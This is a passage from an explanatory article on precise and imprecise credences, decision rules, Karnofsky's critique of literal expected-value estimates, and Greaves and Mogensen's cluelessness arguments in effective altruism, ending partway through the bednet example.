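# Precise credences, imprecise probability and cluelessness in effective altruism

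## What are precise and imprecise credences, and how does each guide a choice?

Effective altruism is a movement and research programme that tries to find and take the actions that do the most good with given resources. Its adherents compare very different charities and causes, often by guessing how probable and how good each result would be and multiplying the two. This practice has drawn two criticisms. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 and 2014 that donors should discount rough estimates heavily. The philosophers Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, and Andreas Mogensen, in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), asked whether anyone's evidence about the distant effects of an action supports a single probability or a ranking of actions. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni has since pursued the same question. Both disputes use terms from decision theory,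 the study of rational choice under uncertainty.

### Credence and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On the orthodox view, usually called Bayesian, a rational person has one exact credence in every proposition. These credences obey the laws of probability, so the credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On the orthodox view, the person should choose an action with the highest expected value.

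Suppose a donor can pay for medicines in rural clinics or for an ambulance service. The medicines would prevent 10 deaths if the government keeps the clinics open next year, and none if it closes them. The ambulances would prevent 4 deaths either way. If the donor has a credence of 0.6 that the clinics will stay open, the medicines have an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 deaths prevented, against 4 for the ambulances, so the donor picks the medicines. With a credence below 0.4, the donor would pick the ambulances. The choice therefore depends on a political forecast for which the donor may have very little evidence.

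### Why some philosophers replace the number with a set

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) explains why someone might give up exact credences, though he ends up rejecting the idea. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, a credence near 0.83 in heads on the next toss is clearly right. A credence of 0.5 that the number of humans born in 1984 was even is also clearly right, though almost nobody has evidence on the question. But suppose a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. An onlooker has no statistics and no obvious symmetry from which to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, so any exact figure, such as 0.54 or 0.18, looks invented.

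More computing power would not help, because the problem is the evidence. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". The usual model replaces the single probability function with a set of functions, called the representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee in which each member holds a complete set of precise opinions. If the members' credences in a proposition range from 0.1 to 0.8, that range is the person's credence. When new evidence comes in, the person updates each function by the ordinary Bayesian rule.

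The model also distinguishes two states of mind that a single credence can't. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias may both have a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads. A representor can assign {0.5} to heads on the tested coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 to heads on the unknown coin. Defenders of precision answer that the two people would respond differently to new evidence, since one more toss would barely change the credence about the tested coin but would change the other a good deal. That is true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it gives an expected-value maximiser no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin. Carr (2019) defends precision differently, arguing that a person with unclear evidence should be uncertain about which exact credence to have and doesn't need a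 set of credences.

One puzzle for imprecise credences is belief inertia. Let q be the prior credence in a hypothesis, and suppose some evidence has probability a if the hypothesis is true and b if it is false. The credence after learning the evidence is aq / (aq + b(1 − q)). If a and b are both above zero, this fraction runs from 0 to 1 as q does. A person who starts with the full range therefore still has the full range however much such evidence arrives. Defenders of imprecision mostly respond that nobody should start with a range that wide, but they then need to explain how wide a range the evidence warrants. Mogensen, who favours imprecision, concedes that no plausible and tractable account exists yet.

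The other puzzle is dilation, in which learning something makes a credence less precise. Someone who knows whether a proposition X is true writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and hides which side is heads. An onlooker who knows nothing about X begins with a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads. The coin lands with "X" showing. It has landed heads if and only if X is true, so the onlooker's credence in heads spreads to the full range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "not X" had come up. Each function in the set has updated correctly, but many philosophers still find the result odd.

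### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which people's behaviour poses a problem for precise credences. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Each bet below pays $100 if the ball drawn is one of its winning colours.

| Choice | Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | I | red | 1/3 |
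| First | II | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Second | III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Second | IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, choosing the known chance each time. If r, b and y are the credences in red, black and yellow, an expected-value maximiser who prefers I to II must have r > b. One who prefers IV to III must have b + y > r + y, and hence b > r, so no probability function fits both preferences.

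How much this proves is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments in which the pattern was rarer than researchers usually suppose. It also describes Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein's rival explanation, that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged the odds. Still, someone who makes these choices after reflection, and trusts that the urn isn't rigged, does not seem plainly confused. A representor allows for the pattern, though how far depends on the rule that connects the set to a choice.

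### Three rules for choosing with a set

Maximising expected value determines which act to choose, except in ties, when an agent has a single probability function. If the agent has a set of functions instead, different acts may have the highest expected value under different functions. Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose in such cases.

- The maximality rule permits an act unless some single alternative has higher expected value on every function in the representor.
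- What Mogensen calls the liberal rule permits an act only if it has the highest expected value (ties allowed) on at least one function.
- The worst-case rule, or Γ-maxmin, looks up each act's lowest expected value across the set and picks the act for which this figure is highest.

Two more options for the donor show how they differ. Mobile nurses would prevent 10 deaths if the clinics close, and none if they stay open. A poster campaign would prevent one death either way. The donor's credence p that the clinics will stay open now runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

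| Programme | Expected deaths prevented at p = 0.2 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 | Maximality | Liberal rule (Mogensen) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic medicines | 2 | 5 | 8 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Mobile nurses | 8 | 5 | 2 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Ambulances | 4 | 4 | 4 | permitted | forbidden | required |
| Posters | 1 | 1 | 1 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

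Every rule excludes the posters, because the ambulances do better on every probability function. Maximality permits the ambulances, since no single programme does better than them on every function. The liberal rule excludes them, because at any value of p either the medicines or the nurses prevent at least 5 deaths in expectation. The worst-case rule selects the ambulances because they are guaranteed to prevent 4 deaths, while the medicines or the nurses might prevent only 2.

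Greaves and Mogensen use "liberal" for different rules. Greaves's liberal criterion is the maximality rule, which permits the ambulances, whereas Mogensen's liberal rule forbids them. Greaves also considers a restrictive criterion, which permits an act only if no alternative has higher expected value on any function. It permits none of the acts in this table.

Each rule has a drawback. Maximality can permit an act, such as the ambulances, that no function in the set ranks first. The liberal rule avoids that, but its verdicts cannot be derived from preferences between pairs. It permits the ambulances when the only alternative is medicines or the only alternative is nurses, but forbids them when both are available. The worst-case rule requires pessimism, and in some problems it obliges people to pay to avoid free information. Mogensen knows of no rule that is better than maximality all things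 considered, and concludes only that maximality is plausible enough that nobody should rely on a ranking it does not support.

The rules differ again in the urn case. Worst-case reasoning yields the common preferences because red's chance of 1/3 beats black's minimum of 0, and in the other choice, black-or-yellow's chance of 2/3 beats the alternative's minimum of 1/3. Maximality yields no preference in either pair, but it permits both popular choices. Mogensen objects to the liberal rule because no single probability function makes both popular choices strictly better than their alternatives. The liberal rule still permits both choices, however, because it permits exactly the same acts as maximality when only two options are available.

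Where the functions disagree about two acts, maximality treats the acts as incomparable, meaning that neither is better in expectation and they are not exactly equal. If two options are exactly equal, adding a dollar to one makes it better. But if the ambulances had prevented 4.1 deaths instead of 4, they would still have been incomparable with the medicines, which were expected to prevent anywhere from 2 to 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this insensitivity to small improvements as what distinguishes incomparability from indifference. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude in *Small amendment arguments* that arguments of this form need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

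### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument for precise credences starts from the demand for a decision rule. Let H be a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A wins $15 if H is false and loses $10 if H is true. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. A bookmaker offers A, waits for an answer, and then offers B. The bettor knows the whole arrangement in advance, learns nothing about H between the offers, and cares only about money, valuing every dollar equally. Anyone who takes both bets gains exactly $5, whether or not H is true.

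For a bettor with credence p in H, bet A has an expected value of 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every credence is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so every precise bettor has reason to take at least one bet. Suppose instead that the bettor's credence is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, as in Elga's example. As p rises across that interval, the expected value of bet A falls from $12.50 to −$5, and that of bet B rises from −$7.50 to $10. Considered one at a time, each bet is incomparable with refusing it, so maximality permits the bettor to turn down both and forgo the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

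Elga holds that no perfectly rational agent would do that, and that defenders of imprecise credences have no good way to forbid it. A rule could tell people to bet on the midpoint of their range, here 0.45, but then a ticket paying $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 to them. It is strange that evidence too thin to fix a probability would fix a price. On another proposal, a person's credence narrows once they act, so refusing A pushes the range up to 0.6–0.8 and makes B attractive. But then putting on a raincoat would likewise make someone confident of rain.

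The natural reply is that a sequence of choices can be irrational even though each choice in it is permissible. Maximality supports this reply when applied to complete plans instead of single bets. Taking both bets is worth $5 on every function and refusing both is worth nothing, so the rule forbids the plan of refusing both and permits the other three. But the reply runs into difficulty at the second bet. Elga compares Sally, who has just refused A, with a Sally who was never offered it. Both have the same beliefs, face the same payoffs from B and care only about money, so it is hard to see why refusing B would be a mistake for one and not the other. Defenders of resolute choice say that people who stick to a plan do better by their own lights than people who reconsider at every step. Elga finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible.

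Bradley and Steele (2014) reject Elga's premise. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, they argue that his assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Elga admits he has no further argument for the premise and can only invite readers to picture the case vividly.

Elga (2012) also withdraws part of his conclusion in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepting that the worst-case rule escapes the argument. Sahlin and Weirich make the same point in defence of the rule in *Unsharp sharpness*. A worst-case bettor who looks ahead sees that after taking A she would also take B, since that turns a possible loss into a sure $5, and that after refusing A she would refuse B and end with nothing. So she takes A. The two bets therefore don't rule out imprecise credences, at least for those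 who can accept the worst-case rule's pessimism. They are a bigger problem for maximality, which needs a separate principle about sequences of choices.

### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues against incomparability, which violates completeness. Completeness is the axiom that, of any two options, a rational agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose Ann owns A and finds it incomparable with B, and would still find them incomparable if either came with a dollar or two less. A trader offers to swap her A for B, and then B for A minus $1. She may accept both swaps, and would then have paid a dollar for something she already had.

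As swindles go this is a poor one, Gustafsson grants, because Ann may just as well stop at B. His improved version turns her caution against her. The trader makes up to four offers and leaves as soon as she accepts one: A minus $1, then A minus $2, then B, then B minus $1. If she refuses all four she keeps A for free. Ann reasons backwards:

1. At the last offer she might take B minus $1, since it is incomparable with A.
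2. At the third offer, refusing B therefore risks ending with B minus $1 and can lead to nothing she prefers to B. She would take B.
3. At the second offer she is in effect choosing between A minus $2 and B. These are incomparable, so she might take A minus $2.
4. At the opening offer, refusing therefore risks A minus $2 and leads to nothing she prefers to A minus $1. She pays the dollar.

The argument assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still open, whatever the agent has turned down before. Without it, Ann can avoid exploitation by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already refused. Having refused B, she will not take B minus $1, and having refused A minus $1, she will not take A minus $2, so she can safely say no at the start. Gustafsson recognizes that such a policy would block his argument. He replies that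 refused options are sunk costs, and that if a sequence of choices is irrational, some choice within it must be. Elga relies on much the same reasoning about Sally. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, objects that money-pump arguments are not theorems and that they depend on a crucial assumption that is probably false. Someone who already accepts incomparable options has little reason to grant separability, since the exploitation depends on it.

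Effective altruists have begun to use these arguments against each other. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, an EA Forum post that shares Elga's paper and its errata, Grilo (2026) agrees that credences should be precise. He therefore sets aside an argument that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action over another, because that argument relies on imprecise credences. Precise credences would give each donor a ranking, but not necessarily the same one, since Elga's thesis allows two rational people with the same evidence to hold different exact credences. In the original choice between medicines and ambulances, a donor with a credence of 0.3 should fund the ambulances and a donor with a credence of 0.6 should fund the medicines, and the two-bets argument gives neither of them a reason to change their credence.

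## Why did Holden Karnofsky refuse to take expected-value estimates literally?

Even a donor with precise credences has to decide how far to trust a rough calculation. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky criticised people who took such calculations at face value, a practice he called "explicit expected value" reasoning. They would estimate how much good a programme did per dollar, admit that the figure was very rough, and still treat it as the programme's expected value because they thought it was as likely to be too low as too high.

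One of his examples came from Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give to effective charities. In 2010 its co-founder Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) considered a charity that spent about 74% of its money on deworming. Published estimates put the cost of deworming at $3.40 per year of healthy life saved. Crouch argued that even if the charity wasted the rest of its money, the cost would rise only to $4.60, so he could recommend it without looking into its other work. Karnofsky had also met many people who held that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, because the stakes were so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value.

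Karnofsky objected that taking expected-value estimates literally ignores how well grounded they are. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Anyone who took the guess literally would let the child drown. If donors took estimates literally, charities would also have little reason to disclose details that might lower them. His simplest case was a choice between a new restaurant with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older restaurant is clearly the better choice, despite its lower average.

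### The Bayesian adjustment

BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, dealt with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. By the same method, the new restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97, and the older one about 4.70. The imaginary reviews work as a prior, so a few real reviews barely change the score, while two hundred far outweigh the imaginary ones.

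Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky measured reliability by the likely size of the error in an estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, supplied the mathematics in a note that GiveWell published with the post. Let t be the true value of a donation, and let its prior be a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The estimate m equals t plus an error, which is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of t given the estimate is proportional to the product of the two curves:

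exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(m − t)² / 2s²)

Adding the exponents gives a quadratic in t, and completing the square turns the product into another normal curve, whose mean is

(μ/σ² + m/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²).

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Doubling the estimate's standard deviation therefore cuts its weight relative to the prior's to a quarter.

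If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula turns an estimate m with error s into m / (1 + s²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. With an error of 3 it becomes 1, and with an error of 10 it becomes about 0.1, so the donor should almost ignore it. Amodei illustrated this with men's heights, using a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3. If a measuring method with an error of 30 inches puts Allan at 100 inches and Bob at 20, the best estimates of their heights are 69.3 and 68.5 inches, less than an inch apart.

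### Pascal's Mugging

Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment named by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an extreme case of explicit expected-value reasoning. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm a huge number of people by magic if the victim refuses. If the stranger claims that paying is worth X, and a cautious victim assigns a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, paying still has an expected value of 0.0001X. However improbable the threat is, the stranger can make X large enough that paying has a higher expected value than refusing.

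Karnofsky supposed instead that the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so he set the standard deviation of its error to X. Putting m = X and s = X into the formula gives an adjusted value of X / (X² + 1), which peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and is just under 1/X when X is large. A claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. The 99.99% discount reduces a claim of one million to 100, while the Bayesian adjustment reduces it to about 0.000001.

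Larger claims count for less because the weight on a claim shrinks roughly with the square of X, while the claim itself grows only in proportion to X. This result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stayed at 10 whatever the mugger said, the adjusted value would be X/101, and a large enough threat would again justify giving in.

### Does the result survive a different prior?

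Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments on the GiveWell post that estimates need adjusting, for the same reason that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he thought Karnofsky had failed to separate the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value from the way people calculate that value, and that the post's argument counted only against raw estimates, not against the rule. Ord was right about the mathematics, since the adjusted figure is itself an expected value.

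In a comment, Amodei read the post as a very general practical objection. On this reading, maximising expected value might be the correct goal in the abstract, but explicit calculations usually mislead because they leave out too much that matters but is hard to compute, and heuristics and intuition tend to be more reliable. He compared the calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. Karnofsky agreed that the language of expected value was sound in concept but troublesome in practice.

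Ord's other objection is more damaging to the treatment of Pascal's Mugging. He held that a normal or log-normal distribution is the wrong one for such cases. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how much Karnofsky's example depends on the normal distribution. Under his prior, a value ten standard deviations above the mean has a probability density about 10²² times lower than the mean, so the model all but rules out extraordinary charities before anyone looks at the evidence. The essay's counterexample is a set of past projects that ruled out an imminent asteroid impact on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs. They cost roughly $100 million and, on the essay's rough figures, every $10,000 saved one existing life and one part in ten billion of humanity's future.

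Large estimates need much less discounting if the prior has a fatter tail. Under a log-normal prior, the logarithm of a donation's value follows a bell curve. Under a power-law prior, the chance of exceeding a given value falls by a constant factor each time that value doubles. Suppose an estimate is typically off by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction (a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms). After adjustment, an estimate of X becomes about 1.28√X under a log-normal prior with median 1 and the same spread, but about 0.37X under a power-law prior with a tail exponent of 1.5.

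| Claimed value | Normal prior, error equal to the claim | Log-normal prior | Power-law prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 13 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 128 | 3,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1,280 | 370,000 |

All three priors imply a discount, but a bigger claim is still worth more under either of the fat-tailed ones. Under the log-normal prior, a bigger claim would be worth less only if the error also grew quickly on the logarithmic scale.

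Karnofsky replied that he agreed with the essay's title. The adjustment defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes without a strong argument that it can affect them, and he had never meant it to defeat the case for other charities. He added that his prior described how good an action is compared with other actions, not the number of lives at stake, so it did not imply that any particular event had a tiny probability.

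Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, considers errors in judging probabilities. In one example, Pascal can't tell muggers with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest from muggers with a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and he meets both kinds equally often. Whenever he judges the chance to be 10⁻¹⁶, he should therefore halve it. An offer that seems worth 1.5 times his wallet is then not worth taking, but one that seems worth 100 times his wallet still is. Larger errors require a larger discount, but the discount is always finite, so some offers will still be big enough to accept. Karnofsky's formula gives a good reason to distrust rough estimates, but it stops the mugger only under particular assumptions about the prior and the error.

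### Can anyone carry out the adjustment?

Expected-value estimates need some adjustment even when no mugger is involved. Suppose two charities would each save 10 lives, and each one's estimate is equally likely to come out at 5 or 15. Each estimate is right on average. But the higher of the two will be 15 three times out of four, so it averages 12.5, and a donor who picks that charity is usually disappointed. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. It gets worse as the number of options grows, and when some estimates are rougher than others, picking the highest tends to favour the rough ones. The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior before choosing.

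The prior is hard to choose. Karnofsky asked whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities, and noted that nobody had the averages for any of these. David Barry, a reader of the post, showed how much the result depends on the prior. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it marked the cutoff for the top 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of up to 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of up to 10, the figure is $260. Karnofsky concluded that he should rely on an intuitive prior, because a prior based only on what he could name and justify would leave out most of what he knew.

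Chris Smith, who had been in charge of GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, rejected this answer in 2019 in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. He argued that Bayesian adjustment works for an organisation with plenty of records of both its expectations and its results, which altruists rarely have. He also didn't think a hunch was a prior. Atheists asked for the probability of an all-powerful god might answer 10%, 1% or 0.001%. These answers express much the same attitude but would lead to very different decisions in an expected-value calculation. Smith added that if Karnofsky really had a prior in his head, he could draw it and do the calculation. In Smith's view, Karnofsky is recommending ordinary critical thinking and describing it in mathematical terms.

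Explicit adjustments are possible. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* reports one for GiveWell's own estimates, building on a 2022 contest entry that put a range on every parameter in GiveWell's model. But carrying out the calculation doesn't show that the prior is right. GiveWell acknowledges in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it doesn't know whether its approach to the optimizer's curse is correct, because checking would require the true values, which it typically never observes.

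### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

By 2014 Karnofsky had a less formal version of the argument, which some readers have found more persuasive. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* contrasts two ways of making decisions. A sequence thinker builds a single model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the result. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several perspectives, notes which option looks best from each, and gives more weight to the perspectives that are more trustworthy.

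In his example, Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, and Charity B does basic research to improve the odds of eventual space colonisation. The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for both, then adjusts for uncertainty. They cut Charity A's figure by 50% for optimistic evidence and a further 50% for doubts about the organisation, which leaves a quarter of the original. They cut Charity B's by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75% for organisational doubts, 80% because experts seem to prefer A, and 95% because charities like A have a better track record, which leaves one part in 8,000. Charity B still wins if its original figure was more than 2,000 times Charity A's, and guesses about the value of colonising space can easily be large enough for that.

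The cluster thinker uses the same information but counts the calculation for Charity B as one point in its favour, and a weak one because the calculation is so uncertain. Charity A has a good and fairly reliable cost estimate, the better organisation, expert support and the better track record, so the cluster thinker chooses A.

Karnofsky caps how much an uncertain argument can count. On his account, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty should get no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. The cap depends on what he calls robustness, roughly the odds that a conclusion would stay the same if one learned more or improved the model behind it. He also wants stranger conclusions to meet a higher standard of robustness.

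Much of his case for the cap concerns errors in reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson had justified signing up for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) with ten propositions, giving each a probability between 50% and 80%. The chance that all ten are true is then between about 0.1% and 11%. If one of them really has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson left out a condition that unlikely, the chance drops to about one in a million at best. Missing conditions usually make an unusual plan look better than it is. Karnofsky also asks what a drunk person should do on finding an apparently sound argument for jumping from a height. Discounting the argument's conclusion would help little, because the person would choose the size of the discount with the same impaired judgement. A fixed limit on the argument's weight would keep the person safe. The cap also makes it harder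 to justify a clear and immediate harm by a speculative later benefit.

Karnofsky also points out that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models without any single one dominating. This is weaker support than it seems, because someone could average the forecasts of many models, maximise expected value, and still have the decision determined by one model that predicted an astronomical payoff. The success of forecasters is a reason to consult many models, but it doesn't show that a decision-maker should limit the influence of very large payoffs.

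Commenters on the GiveWell post focused on that limit. Robert Wiblin imagined a cluster thinker who believes that the solar system is all there is and gives a space-colonisation charity full marks for importance. If astronomers then discovered that the universe was 10²² times larger, the charity's score could not rise, so the decision would stay the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking but fails when the stakes are highest, so its results could be worse on average. Nick Beckstead pointed out that one uncertain argument that an act might cause a nuclear meltdown should outweigh several confident arguments about rudeness and company policy. Karnofsky answered that a moderately certain argument can still matter a lot, and that cluster thinking only prevents extremely uncertain arguments from deciding the matter.

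A technical supplement to the post shows where the cap comes from. Karnofsky combined three models by taking the geometric mean of their probability densities, so a value that is very improbable under any one model loses most of its weight. Owen Cotton-Barratt noticed that the worked example gave medians as if they were expected values, and Karnofsky then supplied both. The most extreme model had a median of about 22,500 and a mean of about 156 billion, while the combination had a median of 961 and a mean of 5,289. Beckstead asked why he hadn't given each model a probability and averaged their expected values, which with equal probabilities would have produced about 52 billion. Karnofsky replied that Beckstead's method suits rival hypotheses of which only one is true, while his models were overlapping ways of looking at one question. Much of the dispute about the cap depends on which method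 is appropriate, and the supplement doesn't settle that.

Karnofsky still thought the world needed more sequence thinking, and needed it more than cluster thinking. Sequence thinking sets out assumptions for others to challenge, so it suits discussion and leads to deeper understanding in the long run. It also produces ideas that conventional opinion would have suppressed, and helps people notice when one problem is far bigger than another. He recommended it for exploring a question, and cluster thinking for making the final choice.

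Neither post calls for imprecise credences. The 2011 model uses a single prior and produces a single expected value. In the 2014 post, a cluster thinker considers several perspectives, which may resemble the members of a representor. The cluster thinker weighs them to reach a decision, whereas the maximality rule would leave the options incomparable. Karnofsky thought an ideal reasoner could behave much like a cluster thinker while still maximising expected value.

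### How Karnofsky came to prioritise AI risk

In 2010 Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog that artificial intelligence carried "enormous risks and upsides", but that the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on the problem, was not a strong opportunity for donors. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute's main claims were wrong or poorly defended and questioned whether its staff were suited to the task. He also rejected the argument that even a small chance that the institute was right justified supporting it, and noted that its own representatives did not rely on that argument. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, told Karnofsky that his complaints were generally either correct or had not been clearly answered in the institute's writing.

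His view of the cause then changed, in a way that fits his account of robustness. In the 2014 post he wrote that he had first resisted the views of "long-term future" effective altruists on global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but had come to regard them as extremely important because people had investigated them more thoroughly than he had realised. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he led, which had grown out of GiveWell, made risks from advanced AI a major priority. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within twenty years. He attached "moderate robustness" to that figure and "high robustness" to a chance of at least 1%. The case he accepted rested on probabilities of this size, well above the "any imaginable probability" he had dismissed in 2011. In 2021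 he argued in a series of essays that AI could make this the most important century in human history, and in 2025 he joined Anthropic.

The online writer tlevin later applied Karnofsky's distinction between sequence and cluster thinking to AI policy. tlevin reported that people at effective altruism conferences often dismissed a particular policy or technical success as useless unless some harder goal was also achieved. tlevin thought such a success could matter a great deal even if the harder goal failed, and called this a difference between the two ways of thinking. A critic replied that a sequence thinker could add that possibility to the model. tlevin answered that people who reason from one simple model tend to leave out such routes to success, and so mistake some steps for necessary ones. The critic doubted there was evidence for this tendency, and thought overlooking a route to success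 was separate from the question of whether to decide with one model or several.

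## How do Greaves and Mogensen get from unknown effects to unranked charities?

Karnofsky's adjustment starts from an estimate, such as the number of lives a charity saves per dollar. But the estimate leaves out most of a donation's effects, because they lie decades or centuries ahead and nobody can foresee them. The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that because of these effects we should reject consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

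Mogensen illustrates the worry with a story from a priest, Max Tremmel. Johann Kühberger, Tremmel's predecessor as director of music at Passau cathedral, told him that he had once saved a boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the boy was Adolf Hitler. Trivial acts can have large effects too. Greaves imagines someone who stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. Stopping changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, and they slightly delay or hurry other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds almost certainly means a different child. Everything that child goes on to do is then an effect of stopping to help.

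Lenman therefore called the foreseeable effects of an act "a drop in the ocean". According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he argued that if rightness depends on actual consequences, people can hardly ever tell whether an important act is right, even when the act is Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust. But anyone can tell that Hitler acted wrongly, so Lenman concluded that consequentialism must be false. Greaves adds that the difficulty isn't only for consequentialists, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

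### Why the unknown effects cancel only in expectation

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought the effects of an act soon fade, like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the effects spread, because the number of people who owe their existence to the old woman's crossing grows with each generation.

The good and bad effects also don't balance out. Suppose each of n independent effects makes the world better or worse by one unit, with equal probability. The total has a mean of zero, but for large n its average distance from zero is about 0.8√n. So 10,000 effects leave a net gain or loss averaging about 80 units, and a million effects leave about 800. If helping the woman is worth one unit, it will rarely decide which act turns out better. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact have better consequences than another.

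In expected value, however, the unforeseeable effects cancel out. Helping the woman might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. If each act has the same chance q of causing a disaster of size D, each has an expected loss of qD, so the difference between them is zero however large D is. This leaves only the foreseeable benefit to the woman. That benefit is no less valuable for being small compared with what else might be at stake, since a human life does not lose value because other lives are also at stake.

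This answer relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities that their evidence does not distinguish. Lenman rejected the principle, as many philosophers do, because it gives contradictory results when applied without limits. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and an onlooker knows only that each book has a cover of a single colour. The onlooker's credence that the book is red should be 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/n if they are the n possible colours.

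Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should still have a credence of 1/2 in heads. Medical statistics usually start from a "flat" prior, which assumes indifference, so a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no reason to believe a doctor's reading of a test. She admits that nobody yet knows how to restrict the principle correctly, but thinks the restricted principle clearly covers the old woman's case. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, Mason (2004) likewise argues that the principle has no independent defence but that practical rationality can't do without it. Burch-Brown (2014) relies on statistical theory instead in *Clues for consequentialists*, arguing that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences even though the results of single acts are unpredictable.

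### Complex cluelessness and the bednets

Greaves calls the old woman's case one of simple cluelessness. A choice between two acts involves complex cluelessness if it meets three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of the first act would systematically tend to be much better than those of the second.
2. There are also some reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

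Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets and has long been among GiveWell's top charities. The standard calculation counted deaths from malaria among children under five but left out how saving those children affects the size of the population. They will probably have children of their own, which would make it larger. But parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer, and studies disagree about whether the fall in births offsets the deaths averted.

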